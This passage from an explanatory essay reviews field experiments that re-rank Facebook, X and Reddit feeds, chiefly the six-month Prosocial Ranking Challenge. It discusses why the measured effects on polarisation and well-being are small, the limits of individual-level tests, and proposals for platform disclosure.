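*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer and larger test, with 9,386 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers over six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension gave participants either the platforms' usual order or one of five alternatives, three of which the team had chosen through a competition among researchers.

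| Alternative | What it did | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of each party | not significant |
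| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible and politically varied news sources | −0.044 |

Together, the five reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. The study found no effect on well-being, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, even among people who got extra news.

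The team tested ten main outcomes, and the polarisation result passed only the usual 5% threshold, so it could be due to chance. It is more believable because all five alternatives had effects in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found something similar. But the five groups shared one control group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate experiments.

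People spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.20 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. The rise on X is surprising because an earlier field experiment on hiding toxic posts, by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, had provided evidence that such posts increase engagement. It suggests that X could have improved its feed in some ways without losing viewing time. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, so the study can't rule out that people used X less on their phones.

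Participants also rated their experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mostly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News was among the best alternatives for reducing polarisation but among the worst for users' experience, so a platform that ranked by satisfaction surveys would probably reject it.

### Why the effects on people are so small

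An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is hard to notice. If the answers follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person with a changed feed would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person with the usual feed about 50.8% of the time. Gauthier and colleagues estimated even smaller effects on polarisation, and effects of at most 0.033 standard deviations on well-being. In the experiments that lasted months, changing the ranking usually moved polarisation or well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, even when it changed the feed a great deal.

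One reason is that much of the feed isn't about politics. Iyer reports that links to political news made up 3.9% of what US adults saw on Facebook around the 2020 election. Replacing half of those links would change about 2% of the feed. Posts from untrustworthy sources also make up little of what most people see, because a small group sees most of them.

Scrolling also takes up a small part of the day. Participants in the ten-day X experiment averaged 44 minutes a day on the site. If seeing fewer hostile posts made someone 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale during those minutes and had no effect on the other 15 or so waking hours, their average anger over the day would fall by about 0.2 points. That is less than 0.01 standard deviations if the standard deviation of people's daily anger is 25 points. Answers to questions about life satisfaction or feelings towards a party also reflect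 family, health, work and years of political experience, which a new ranking doesn't change.

Effects this small are hard to detect. A simple comparison needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. Surveying people beforehand reduces this number, but the ten-day study would still have had little chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the six-month study. A small experiment that finds "no effect" on well-being has usually ruled out only much larger effects.

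A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a ranking harms one user in 20 by half a standard deviation and leaves the rest alone, the average effect is 0.025 standard deviations. On a platform with 200 million users, 10 million people would be harmed. Researchers can't distinguish this from a tiny effect on everyone using the average alone, so they would need to look separately at the people who see the most harmful material.

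Stray and colleagues' 1.5-degree improvement sounds larger when compared with national trends. They equate it with about two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States. But they measured it while people were still using the changed feeds, so the result doesn't show that the improvement would last if the feeds changed back. They still argue for changing feeds because platforms could do so for everyone and leave the change in place. Other attempts to reduce polarisation have a larger average effect, 5.4 degrees, but most consist of a single session.

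### What a test on individuals misses

Like Facebook's holdouts, these experiments can't measure changes in what producers post, because nearly everyone else keeps the old feed. A politician with a million followers has no reason to write differently if only 50 of them see fewer insults, but might stop posting insults if the platform changed everyone's feed, just as some European parties said that Facebook's 2018 ranking had pushed them towards attacks.

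Stray and colleagues expect such responses to increase the benefits, which is plausible. But producers could also game the new ranking, for instance by filling their posts with empty expressions of compassion, and a test on individuals wouldn't detect that either.

The chronological feeds used for comparison also contain posts by people who have learned which posts the ranking promotes. If Twitter users had become angrier to get more likes, anger would have risen in both timelines that Milli and colleagues compared, and the difference between them would understate the ranking's influence. On Facebook, people with a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found through ranked feeds and shared.

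### What platforms could measure and publish

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, proposed in its 2025 report *Better Feeds* that platforms do more of this measurement themselves. The report asks platforms to disclose the data and weights their recommendation systems use and the metrics they use to judge long-term value to users. It also asks them to run long-term holdout experiments, publish the overall results and have independent auditors check them.

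Published weights would help outsiders tell when a ranking had changed during a study. Platforms' own holdout experiments could include phones, which browser extensions can't reach, and enough people to detect very small effects. But to measure how a ranking changes what people write, a platform would have to introduce it in some countries or language communities before others and publish how posts changed in each.
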